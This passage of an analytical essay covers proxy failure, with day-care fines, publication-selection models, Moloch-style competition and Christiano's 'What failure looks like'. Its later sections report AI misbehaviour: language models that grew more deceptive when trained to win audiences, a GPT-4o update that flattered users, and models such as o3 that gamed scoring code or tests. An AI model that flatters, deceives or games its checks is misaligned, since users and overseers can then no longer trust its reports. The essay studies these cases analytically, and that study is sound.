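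| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 13–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 19.5 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

The fine more than doubled lateness, which stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended. One explanation is that parents had seen the teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience, but the fine turned her time into something they could buy. In this account, they continued to see it that way even when the price fell to zero. This would be an example of *motivation crowding*, in which an outside incentive weakens a motive people already had.

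Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation, in which nobody's motives change. The contract didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents may have worried that the centre would eventually expel their child. When the centre introduced a small fine, they learned that this was probably the worst it would do, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Even completely selfish parents would behave as the parents in Haifa did, and Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either explanation.

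Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, later repeated the experiment over 18 weeks with records for each family. Lateness again rose with the fine, and this time rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among families who had often been late before. Both findings fit either of two explanations. Parents may have come to see the teacher's time as a commodity and used more of it when it was free, or they may simply have learned that lateness has no serious consequences.

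When a French city fined parents for late pick-ups, lateness fell in the first year, unlike in Haifa. The city had involved parents in planning the scheme and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had less reason to see the fine as an ordinary price or as the worst that could happen, so this case doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either.

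Experiments can give more direct evidence of motives by recording what people do when they are free to choose. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised some nursery-school children a certificate for drawing. One or two weeks later, with no certificate on offer, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had never received one. Children who had received the certificate as a surprise didn't lose interest.

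Psychologists then disagreed about how general the effect was. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce interest in a task, except when people expect a tangible reward just for taking part. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reduced interest more broadly, while praise tended to increase it. Metrics are hard to classify as either rewards or praise, because a mark or a step count tells people how well they are doing, as praise does, and may also bring a reward.

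Crowding out also explains only half of value capture. A child who draws less has lost some interest in drawing but hasn't necessarily come to care about certificates. To show value capture, researchers would also have to find that people kept pursuing the measure for its own sake after the reward ended.

### When is a change of values a loss?

People who really have come to value a metric may not have lost anything, because people also change their values when they learn. Nguyen avoided exercise for the first two decades of his life and thought of it as time on a treadmill to burn calories. His younger self might well have dismissed the pleasures of climbing, but he would have been wrong. So we can't call a change in values a loss just because the person would once have rejected it.

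People also often choose capture. Many buy a Fitbit because they know they won't walk enough without one, and someone who becomes a little obsessed with steps may be healthier and happier than before. Nguyen accepts that the benefits of capture can outweigh its harms, but he replies that consenting to a value doesn't make it fit. He compares adopting such a value to accepting a phone's licence agreement, which we can accept or refuse but can't change. Still, a standard value may happen to suit the person who adopts it. Some climbers flourish on the difficulty scale that made Nguyen miserable.

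Shared metrics also let people do things together that they couldn't do alone. Countries that want to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates need a target that everyone understands the same way. Metrics can help hold powerful people to account as well. According to 99% Invisible, Nguyen gives the example of the New York police, where clear figures on arrests and closed cases at first exposed corruption and bias, but officers later learned to game them. If every precinct had judged itself by its own subtle standards, outsiders would have found it much harder to see which were failing.

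One way to tell loss from learning is by *reflective endorsement*, or whether people would approve of the change if they understood how it had happened and could compare their new values with the old ones. Nguyen endorses his love of climbing but not his years of chasing journal rankings. But fully captured people may use the metric to judge the change. Nguyen noticed something was wrong because he was bored, but he acknowledges that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessman who cares only about money. Such people may feel no dissatisfaction to reflect on.

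Philosophers also look for *adaptive preferences*, which people form because their options are limited, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If most law schools abandoned their commitment to poor communities, applicants might stop wanting that kind of education because so few schools offered it. Their satisfaction with the schools available would be poor evidence that nothing had been lost. We could check whether the preference came back when the option did. But not every adaptation is a loss, since a runner with a bad knee may sensibly learn to love swimming.

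For proxy failure, it may be more useful to ask what people would do if improving the measure no longer served the goal. A woman who walks for her health will stop when her knees begin to hurt, while someone who has come to value the step count itself may carry on. We can apply this test without deciding which values are best. However, it only shows whether people still care about the goal, and a society might be right to give up some of its old goals.

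The available experiments are too short to show whether captured values last. Gneezy and Rustichini followed parents for three or four weeks after the fine ended, and Lepper and his colleagues tested the children within about two weeks. The law school research covers a longer period but doesn't measure what the same applicants valued before they saw the rankings. It also can't show what happens once the people who remember the old values are gone. Nguyen could return to the questions that drew him to philosophy, but most students who apply to law school today were born after the rankings began.

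## How competition rewards those who pursue the proxy

Competition can change how a whole population behaves without changing what anyone cares about, whereas the travellers who skipped the opera for their step counts had come to care about steps. Suppose two farming communities start out equally rich. One reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the other spends part of its income on music and festivals and grows by 4%. After 100 years, the community that spends on music has slightly more than a quarter of the combined wealth, and after 500 years it has less than 1%, even though nobody has changed their mind about music.

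This is selection, and the argument's fifth premise depends on it. Selection requires only that competitors differ, that the differences affect who survives or grows, and that successors inherit them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that research methods meet all three conditions. Scientists use different methods, some methods produce more publications and therefore better jobs, and students learn their methods from supervisors who got those jobs.

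### A model of bad science

Smaldino and McElreath's model has 100 laboratories that compete by publishing papers. The goal is reliable knowledge, and the proxy is essentially the number of papers. In each time step a lab may test a new hypothesis, which has a one in ten chance of being true. The lab's *power*, W, is the probability that it gets a positive result if the hypothesis is true. Its *effort*, e, runs from 1 to 100 and represents how careful it is. False hypotheses sometimes produce positive results too, with probability

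α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e),

so careful labs make fewer of these mistakes. But careful work is slow, and the probability that a lab starts a study in a given step is

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e.

In the model, journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. All labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The table shows what the formulas imply for labs that test only new hypotheses and have the same power but different levels of effort.

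| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings published per 100 steps | False findings published per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one, and 88% of them are wrong. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies and, in the model, carelessness doesn't make real effects harder to detect. But readers can't tell its 8 true findings from its 60 false ones.

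After each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's methods, occasionally with a small random change. A slightly less careful lab publishes more, so it is more likely to found new labs. Over a million steps, average effort fell and false findings multiplied, even though no lab cheated or lowered its own standards.

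Smaldino and McElreath tested whether replication, which can expose false results, would keep effort from falling. In their model, a failed replication took 100 times as many points from the original lab as a paper earned. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached the minimum. They looked for the reason in a simpler version with equal numbers of careful and careless labs. With enough replication, the careful labs scored higher on average, but the few careless labs lucky enough never to be caught scored highest. Since new labs tend to come from the very top of the field, careless methods still spread.

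In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and found that the original program had mistakenly ignored each lab's own tendency to replicate. In the corrected version, labs do more and more replications, because journals always publish them, until nearly every study is a replication. But labs do them carelessly, and effort eventually falls so low that new positive results are easy to get and labs go back to seeking them. The false-positive rate still ends up at about 67%.

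Real science shows some of the same signs. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over five decades, even though a well-known paper had warned about the problem in 1962. Evolutionary biologists hired by France's national research centre in 2013 had published 22 papers on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. These figures fit the model, but they would look much the same if scientists were deliberately doing quick studies to get jobs. Smaldino and McElreath accept that the evidence can't show how much each process contributes.

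### When selection rewards good work

In this model, being careful only slows a lab down. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, change that assumption by letting effort also improve a lab's choice of hypotheses, for example because its members work out the theory first. If every hypothesis has the same chance of being true whatever the lab does, effort falls to its minimum as before, whether that chance is 1% or 25%. But if careless labs test hypotheses with a 1% chance and the most careful labs get close to 25%, high effort can last, because a lab that cuts corners picks worse hypotheses, gets fewer positive results and publishes less.

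In this version of the model, a field that starts out careless enough will stay careless. Good science also requires methods that can keep false positives rare, at about 8% or less in one set of results. Still, the model shows that pressure to publish needn't ruin research, because competition favours whatever raises the proxy, and good work sometimes does.

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) includes people who care about the goal and can decide how hard to work for it, which neither of the previous models does. It represents the proxy and the goal as two directions, with each person's way of working pointing somewhere between them. Suppose the directions are 45 degrees apart. Someone who aims at the goal gains 0.71 points on the proxy for each unit of effort, while someone who aims at the proxy gains 1. To match that score,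 the first person must work 1.41 times as hard. In the model, effort reduces a person's utility in proportion to its square, so the first person loses twice as much utility to effort.

When competition is mild, people who aim at the goal put in the extra effort and contribute a great deal. When only the top 10% count as winners, many of them give up, including some of the most talented. Losers also risk being replaced by newcomers who copy a winner's way of working, so the population drifts towards the proxy. In one set of runs, people contributed most to the goal when about 60% of them counted as losers. With less competition they had too little reason to work, and with more they became discouraged. If people also get satisfaction from the goal itself, the drift stops before everyone aims purely at the proxy. This differs importantly from Smaldino and McElreath's result, although we can't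 learn from the model how strong such motives are in a real laboratory or bank.

### Language models that compete for an audience

New laboratories take years to grow out of old ones, but a company can compare advertisements in minutes and keep the ones that work. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested how this kind of selection affects language models. They gave two small models, Qwen and Llama, descriptions of electronic products from Amazon, and each model wrote two sales pitches per product. Another language model played twenty customers with different biographies, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

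They did the same with campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. The trained models then competed against the originals on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for deception and other harms. The table gives results for the second version of the training.

| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Harm measured | Before training | After training |
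|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more persuasive, and in most cases more deceptive, despite instructions to be truthful. One model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. In the last row, however, Llama won more attention on social media while spreading less disinformation.

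El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which look larger than the absolute changes. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about 3 more misleading pitches in every 1,000, and the 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media to about 3 more false posts in every 100. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. The mismatch makes little difference to the conclusion, since Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%.

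Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's new product descriptions to the old ones in 520 of 925 comparisons, though this doesn't show that the misleading descriptions were the ones that won. The increases in harm depended more on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Simulated customers also never receive the product. A real customer who paid for a silicone case and got a plastic one could return it and leave a bad review, which would give a seller some reason to be honest.

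### Competition over the very long run

If competition can erode careful methods and honest advertising, it might also erode other things people value. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls this *value erosion*. AI developers in a close race have a reason to cut corners on safety, and Dafoe points out that the same applies to any human value that conflicts with competitive performance. He suggests that global competition may already be eroding privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In the long run, he thinks, competition could spread countries, companies or AI systems that lock in bad values. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that when one group adopts some advantage, all the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to the fitter group.

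Scott Alexander's blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularized the idea and named it after a god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. One of his examples is the competition for houses near good schools. If both parents in some families take jobs to bid more, other families have to do the same or move away. In the end, the families live in much the same houses as before but have less time with their children. In any contest over some X, Alexander writes, people may get the chance to "throw some other value under the bus for improved X". People who do so get ahead, anyone who refuses eventually disappears, and this continues until nothing is left to trade away.

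Alexander doesn't think we have reached that point. Spare resources let people pursue some things that don't help them compete, and physical limits restrain even ruthless competitors, since an exhausted worker produces little. People can also coordinate. Sometimes competitors win by giving people what they want, as when a restaurant does well because its food is good. He expects technology to weaken these protections.

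In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), which Dafoe cites, Bostrom described where such a process could lead. In one scenario, minds run as software and can copy themselves, so their numbers grow until they can barely pay for the computers they run on. Humour, art, dancing and much of our social life may have evolved partly to show off qualities that are hard to fake. If a trusted agency could inspect a mind and certify its abilities, these displays would be a waste of time. Minds that still enjoyed them would lose out to minds that only worked.

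In Bostrom's other scenario, minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do each task better. Eventually the economy consists of these programs trading with one another. It might be far more productive and intricate than ours, with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom doesn't predict this outcome, but he argues that evolution could keep producing more complex and intelligent systems while removing everything that makes them worth having.

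Whether competition would eliminate enjoyment and consciousness depends on whether they put a system at a disadvantage. If an intelligent system needs consciousness to think well, or gets it without using extra resources, competition would not favor systems that lack it. Similarly, Stewart and Plotkin found that careful research survived when it helped labs publish. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a system compete, so Bostrom's second scenario is harder to assess than his first.

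### Compete now and spend later

Carl Shulman questions whether people have to give up their values to compete. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), he considers a race to settle other star systems. Settlers who want to create happiness can travel just as fast as settlers who want only to spread. Sending out the next ships takes only a small part of what each star provides, so settlers can use the rest for whatever they value. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). If a rival with very different values finds a good way to gain influence, people with similar resources can usually copy it and later use the influence for their own purposes.

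In the example of the two communities, the music lovers could reinvest everything for 500 years, still own half of the wealth, and then hold far larger festivals than their ancestors did. Selection would have favoured patience, which is compatible with loving music.

This seems a strong reply for values that can wait, but some can't. Parents who work long hours to afford a house can't make up the missed evenings when their children are 30. The plan also requires the music lovers to keep loving music through 500 years without any, and people who pursue a proxy for long enough may come to care about it instead. And if their rivals are still growing when the festivals begin, the music lovers will start to fall behind again, unless spending sets them back as little as Shulman expects.

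Copying a rival can also destroy what the copier wanted to protect. If Bostrom's unconscious programs won because consciousness used too many resources, conscious beings could match them only by giving up consciousness. They would then need a reliable way to restore it later, even though no conscious being would be left to notice it was gone.

### Rules that stop a race

People can also agree to stop competing in harmful ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* lists another of Alexander's examples, in which 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before pollution, and each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone uses one, each farm earns $700. But if one farmer switches off his filter, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. A rule that requires filters, enforced with inspections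 and fines, makes all of them better off.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness might win if they were only 95% selfish. In the lake example, this wouldn't be enough on its own. A farmer who gives his own profit a weight of 95% and everyone else's a weight of 5% would still switch off his filter, because the $299 he gains counts as about $284, while the $999 the others lose in total counts as only about $50. But slightly unselfish farmers might report a polluter or vote for inspections, which completely selfish ones might leave to somebody else.

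Funders and journals could also change the rules of scientific competition. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, modelled a funder that picks at random among proposals that pass a test of rigour. In the model, this reduced false findings even though labs still competed to publish, and it worked better when journals also published negative results. Publishing negative results without such funding made the literature more reliable but was less likely to improve the labs' methods. The funder still has to judge rigour, though, and labs may learn to look rigorous without being so.

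Rules work less well if competitors can go elsewhere. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election material, the company's system blocked them. They could still run the experiment on Qwen and Llama, whose weights anyone can download. Similarly, a country can regulate its own companies but has little control over a rival country's. Bostrom concluded that in some circumstances only a worldwide policy could prevent the futures he described, for example by taxing those who merely compete and supporting those who live well. That would require a single authority at the highest level, which might make mistakes and would have no rival to expose them.

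### Too little selection

Competition can also protect a goal, since companies with bad internal targets tend to lose money. Economists often rely on this, but Braganza doubts it works for a whole society, because it is unclear what would select against bad targets at that level.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the real danger is the lack of selection between cultures. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he argues that cultures used to be numerous, small and poor. Those with harmful customs often lost wars, starved or died of disease, and others took their place. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, and wealth and peace protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. Their values also change quickly as people follow activists and fashions, but there is little selection against values that make a society less likely to last. Hanson therefore expects many of the changes to be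 harmful. His main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. If this continues, he expects small, insular groups that have many children, such as the Amish, to eventually make up much of the world's population.

A culture with low birth rates is bad at reproducing itself, but it isn't necessarily bad for the people in it. Many couples who have one child wanted one child. They may also have responded to the cost of housing and education, in which case competition is part of the cause of low birth rates. If societies competed as hard as they once did, as Hanson proposes, those with harmful customs would disappear sooner, but so would those that devoted too much to anything that didn't help them win.

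Dafoe and Hanson could both be right, because selection can be strong among companies and weak among the cultures they belong to. A company that neglects profit may fail within a few years, but a society could survive for generations while mistaking profit for welfare.

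## How fast technology widens the gap between what can and cannot be measured

A century ago, a society that mistook profit for welfare could raise profit only as fast as people thought of ways to do it. The argument's sixth premise is that fast technological change speeds up the search for ways to raise a measure sooner than it helps anyone see what the measure leaves out. The best-known case for this premise is the first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). It concerns machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, in which a program repeatedly adjusts itself to improve a score.

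### Persuading Bob and helping Bob

Christiano imagines someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for a candidate, Alice. They can try many approaches and keep whichever works. They can also build a model that predicts Bob's behaviour and use it to find actions that lead him to vote for Alice. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for her is harder, because that depends on whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, and trial and error won't settle that before polling day. The helper has to understand the subject well enough to know why a piece of advice is good.

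Christiano lists five pairs of goals that differ in this way:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them work out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising the life satisfaction that people report | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

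Goals that can be measured quickly are easier to pursue. Suppose a company sells a maths app to schools. It can write 200 versions of a lesson, show each one to a few hundred pupils, and know by the next morning which version most of them finished. With machine learning it might try 200,000 versions. But if the company wants to know which version leaves pupils curious about maths at the age of 30, it has to wait about 20 years, and faster computers can't shorten that wait. By then it will have replaced the lesson so many times that the results will be about a version nobody uses.

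Machine learning may help with goals that are hard to measure, but Christiano claims it helps much more with goals that are easy to measure, because a program can try a huge number of strategies and score each one. Companies and governments already favour goals they can measure, and he expects machine learning to push them further in that direction.

At present, people who think and talk about the future they want have a real influence on where society goes. Christiano expects their reasoning to lose influence to methods refined by trial and error, until the pursuit of easily measured goals decides society's direction. In the future he describes, companies at first profit by giving customers something of value, but eventually profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Police forces eventually make people feel safer by hiding their own failures and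 suppressing complaints. Investors who want to improve the world end up surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have improved it.

This could take a while, and the early years might be pleasant. People do get richer, and they notice some of the failures, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. But the system grows more complicated until nobody can work out the repairs by reasoning alone. People then hand the repairs to machine learning as well, which requires another measurable target. For example, a government might train a program to detect misleading crime figures and reward it for every case that inspectors confirm. The program would get better at finding the kind of case inspectors can confirm, and might miss the rest.

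The argument assumes that nobody has solved *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their users want. In a discussion below the essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he was describing a likely form of failure rather than predicting one. He also said the period in which people could still change course might look quite short to an onlooker, because he expected this kind of AI to arrive only shortly before technological change became much faster.

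### Police figures and academic papers

Christiano doesn't say how much of society AI would have to run before these problems became serious. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Sam Clarke (2020) interprets him as meaning a very large share of the economy, including law enforcement and lawmaking. Clarke also notes that nothing in the story directly kills everyone, so it is an existential catastrophe only if the result becomes permanent.

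To gauge how bad such a world might be, Clarke looks at two systems in which people already pursue easily measured goals. One is CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' pay and promotion. At first it seems to have made cities much safer. Later, officers under-reported crimes to keep crime figures down and targeted people of the same race and age as known offenders to keep their activity figures up. In one year, New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. Clarke, who takes these claims from a podcast, thinks it plausible that the pressure left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. A 40% fall in crime would still be a large improvement, though other policies that began at about the same time may have caused it.

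The other system is the pressure on academics to publish. Clarke thinks it does some harm but may well do more good, since universities still produce a lot of important work and nobody has an obviously better replacement.

AI could make such cases worse. Human institutions have checks and balances, and the people in them have common sense. These institutions are also fairly easy to investigate, which is how the police officers got caught. Clarke worries that an AI system pursuing a simple measure may lack these protections and be harder to investigate. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that we can inspect a machine-learning system much more closely than a human brain, so an institution needn't become harder to understand if AI replaces its employees one at a time. He agreed that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand.

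Shah also questioned whether a crude measure is always worse than what it replaces. Clarke had cited American police departments that use software to predict crime. The software is biased against people of colour, but departments keep using it because it is cheap and helps them meet their targets. Shah asked whether we would prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias if we knew all the long-term effects. Clarke accepted that an algorithm with a simple goal may sometimes be better than people with a bad one, but added that each use could make it harder to give up such algorithms later, when they are more powerful.

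### Vinegar, clicks and missing data

One of the three objections Grue_Slinky raised in the post *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* draws on the history of computing. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He tried it on his own diet and told his wife he would eat whatever the computer recommended. It recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the computer recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a diet by common sense.

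Grue_Slinky thinks people usually try a new method on everything, soon notice where it gives silly answers, and stop using it there. Computers did not make people forget love, honour and justice, though someone in 1950 might have worried that they would, since nobody could calculate these things.

People who replied to the post argued that Christiano's story applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, which has no historical precedent. They also pointed out that Dantzig's computer only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas a system that acts by itself may do something harmful before anyone looks. Dantzig was also lucky that the error was so obvious. If the program had produced a sensible-looking menu that lacked a vitamin he hadn't thought to include, he might have followed it for months.

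Another objection was that companies were using machine learning widely by 2019, and Grue_Slinky saw no particular sign of the problem. One reader replied by mentioning concerns about fairness in AI, since nobody can measure how fair a program is. Another cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that social media programs designed to maximise clicks learn to make users' political views more extreme, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Russell blames this for serious damage to democracy. The same reader added that Yann LeCun of Facebook had said the company changed its methods some time before.

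Grue_Slinky also asked why Christiano had singled out measurement, since one could tell a worrying story about machine learning's other weaknesses too. It needed huge amounts of data and was bad at working out what causes what. GDP, for instance, is easy to measure, but a country has only a few hundred figures for it, so AI might improve the study of individual markets faster than the study of whole economies. The reply was that AI would probably overcome these other weaknesses, and that getting it to do what people mean instead of what they measure was the problem most likely to remain.

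### What people click on and what they want

Every time someone opens a social media app, the company behind it uses machine learning to raise a measurable quantity, so these companies are a good test of whether the problem has begun to show. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter's ranking system, which favoured tweets that users were likely to click on, reply to or share. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the tweets that the system put at the top of about 800 users' timelines, and the ones those users would have seen in chronological order. They then asked the users how the tweets made them feel and whether they wanted to see them.

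Of the political tweets the system selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the selected tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the selected political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer these tweets to the chronological ones. They did slightly prefer the system's choices across tweets on all subjects. Clicks and replies were therefore a bad guide to which political tweets people wanted to see, though a passable guide to what they wanted in general.

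Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the tweets by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts from their own side. What people say they want is another proxy, and it leaves out features of its own. It is also more expensive, because someone has to ask users, while Twitter could record every click for free. If a company can get a better measure by paying for surveys, the goal isn't impossible to measure, and part of the difficulty is cost.

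The audit supports Christiano's claim that measurable goals can steer technology away from what people want, though the differences were moderate. It measured the gap at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the gap was growing. It also didn't test Russell's claim that feeds make people more predictable by changing what they want.

### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a new reward to the model's training, based on how often users gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened an older one that had limited flattery.

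The update had scored well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was behaving slightly oddly, but the company had no specific test for flattery. It gave the scores and the users' reactions more weight than the testers' judgement, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, which fits Grue_Slinky's view that people notice when a method fails. But the flattery, like Dantzig's vinegar, was easy to notice. A model that flattered people a little less might have passed the same tests and drawn far fewer complaints, and users who enjoyed the praise had no reason to report it. OpenAI also said it would test for flattery in future, which helps with this fault but not with faults nobody has thought to test for.

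### Models that game their scores

This problem can affect even programming tasks, although a program either works or doesn't. Developers usually judge the work by running automatic tests, and a model can pass a test without doing the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described several examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated.

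METR found that o3 cheated in some way in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. METR suggested that this was partly because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. The model also seemed able to recognise that it was cheating. When METR asked it ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

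*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI models game programming tests. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any model that passes has gamed the test. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Cheating almost disappeared when the researchers hid the tests, but a model that can't see the tests also can't use them to find honest mistakes.

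Both measurements date from 2025, and newer models may cheat more or less often. But o3 pursued the high scores its training had rewarded even though its answers to METR showed that it could tell what the user wanted. This exposes a weakness in the hopeful reply to Christiano that AI will get better at understanding what people mean. An AI system could become excellent at judging hard-to-measure goals while companies continued to use it, or train it, to pursue easily measured ones.

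### Proofs, philosophy and freelance work

If Christiano is right about measurement, AI should improve fastest where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics comes close to the ideal case. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker will accept it only if every step follows. A model can then make thousands of attempts and learn from each result without human help. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which introduces two versions of the AI company's latest model, reports that the model wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a formal language in 30 hours. The proof dates from the 1990s and is famously long and difficult.

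A formal proof is also an unusually good proxy. If the checker accepts the proof and the formal statement matches what the mathematician intended, the theorem is true, no matter how hard the model searched for the proof. Few other goals have such a reliable test, and even this one doesn't measure which theorems are worth proving.

Software is the next best case. METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

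The same update includes tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made much of the progress in coding and maths with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. One reason models do worse on tasks that require judgement is that this method is harder to use when nobody can define success or when success takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

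But Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He cites a test in which models try to match experts' scores for more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. The models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend continues they will match the experts in the first half of 2028. On a set of realistic legal tasks, the best OpenAI model completed none in March 2026 and about 16% in November.

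Todd gives two reasons to expect this to continue. Tasks differ in how quickly and accurately people can check them, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. Models also apply some of what they learn on easily checked tasks to other tasks. He accepts that creative writing, conceptual reasoning and *research taste* (the ability to pick good problems and experiments) may be improving more slowly than average, but he thinks AI is only a couple of years behind overall on tasks that are harder to check.

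Some of Todd's evidence is about goals that are easier to measure than they sound. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste, measures how much computing power models need to reach a given result when they plan experiments to improve an AI system. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much as the best human expert. Planning experiments well takes judgement, but a computer could check whether the plan had worked, whereas the choice of which problem to study may take decades to prove right. Todd also reports that readers in a newspaper quiz preferred AI-written passages to those of famous authors more than half the time, and that books with a substantial amount of AI-written text now bring in about 10% of book revenue. A quick choice between two passages is a fairly weak guide to which book someone would be glad to have read.

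The Remote Labor Index is a better test, because it uses real commercial work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The projects had taken professionals about 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's work as at least as good as the professional's. The best system in October 2025 met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

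No proof checker can verify that an animation is good, so this is strong evidence that AI can improve at tasks a computer can't mark. It also weakens at least a simple form of Christiano's premise. If models can learn to satisfy a demanding client, companies don't have to choose between using AI and pursuing goals that only people can judge.

### How large a lag is two years?

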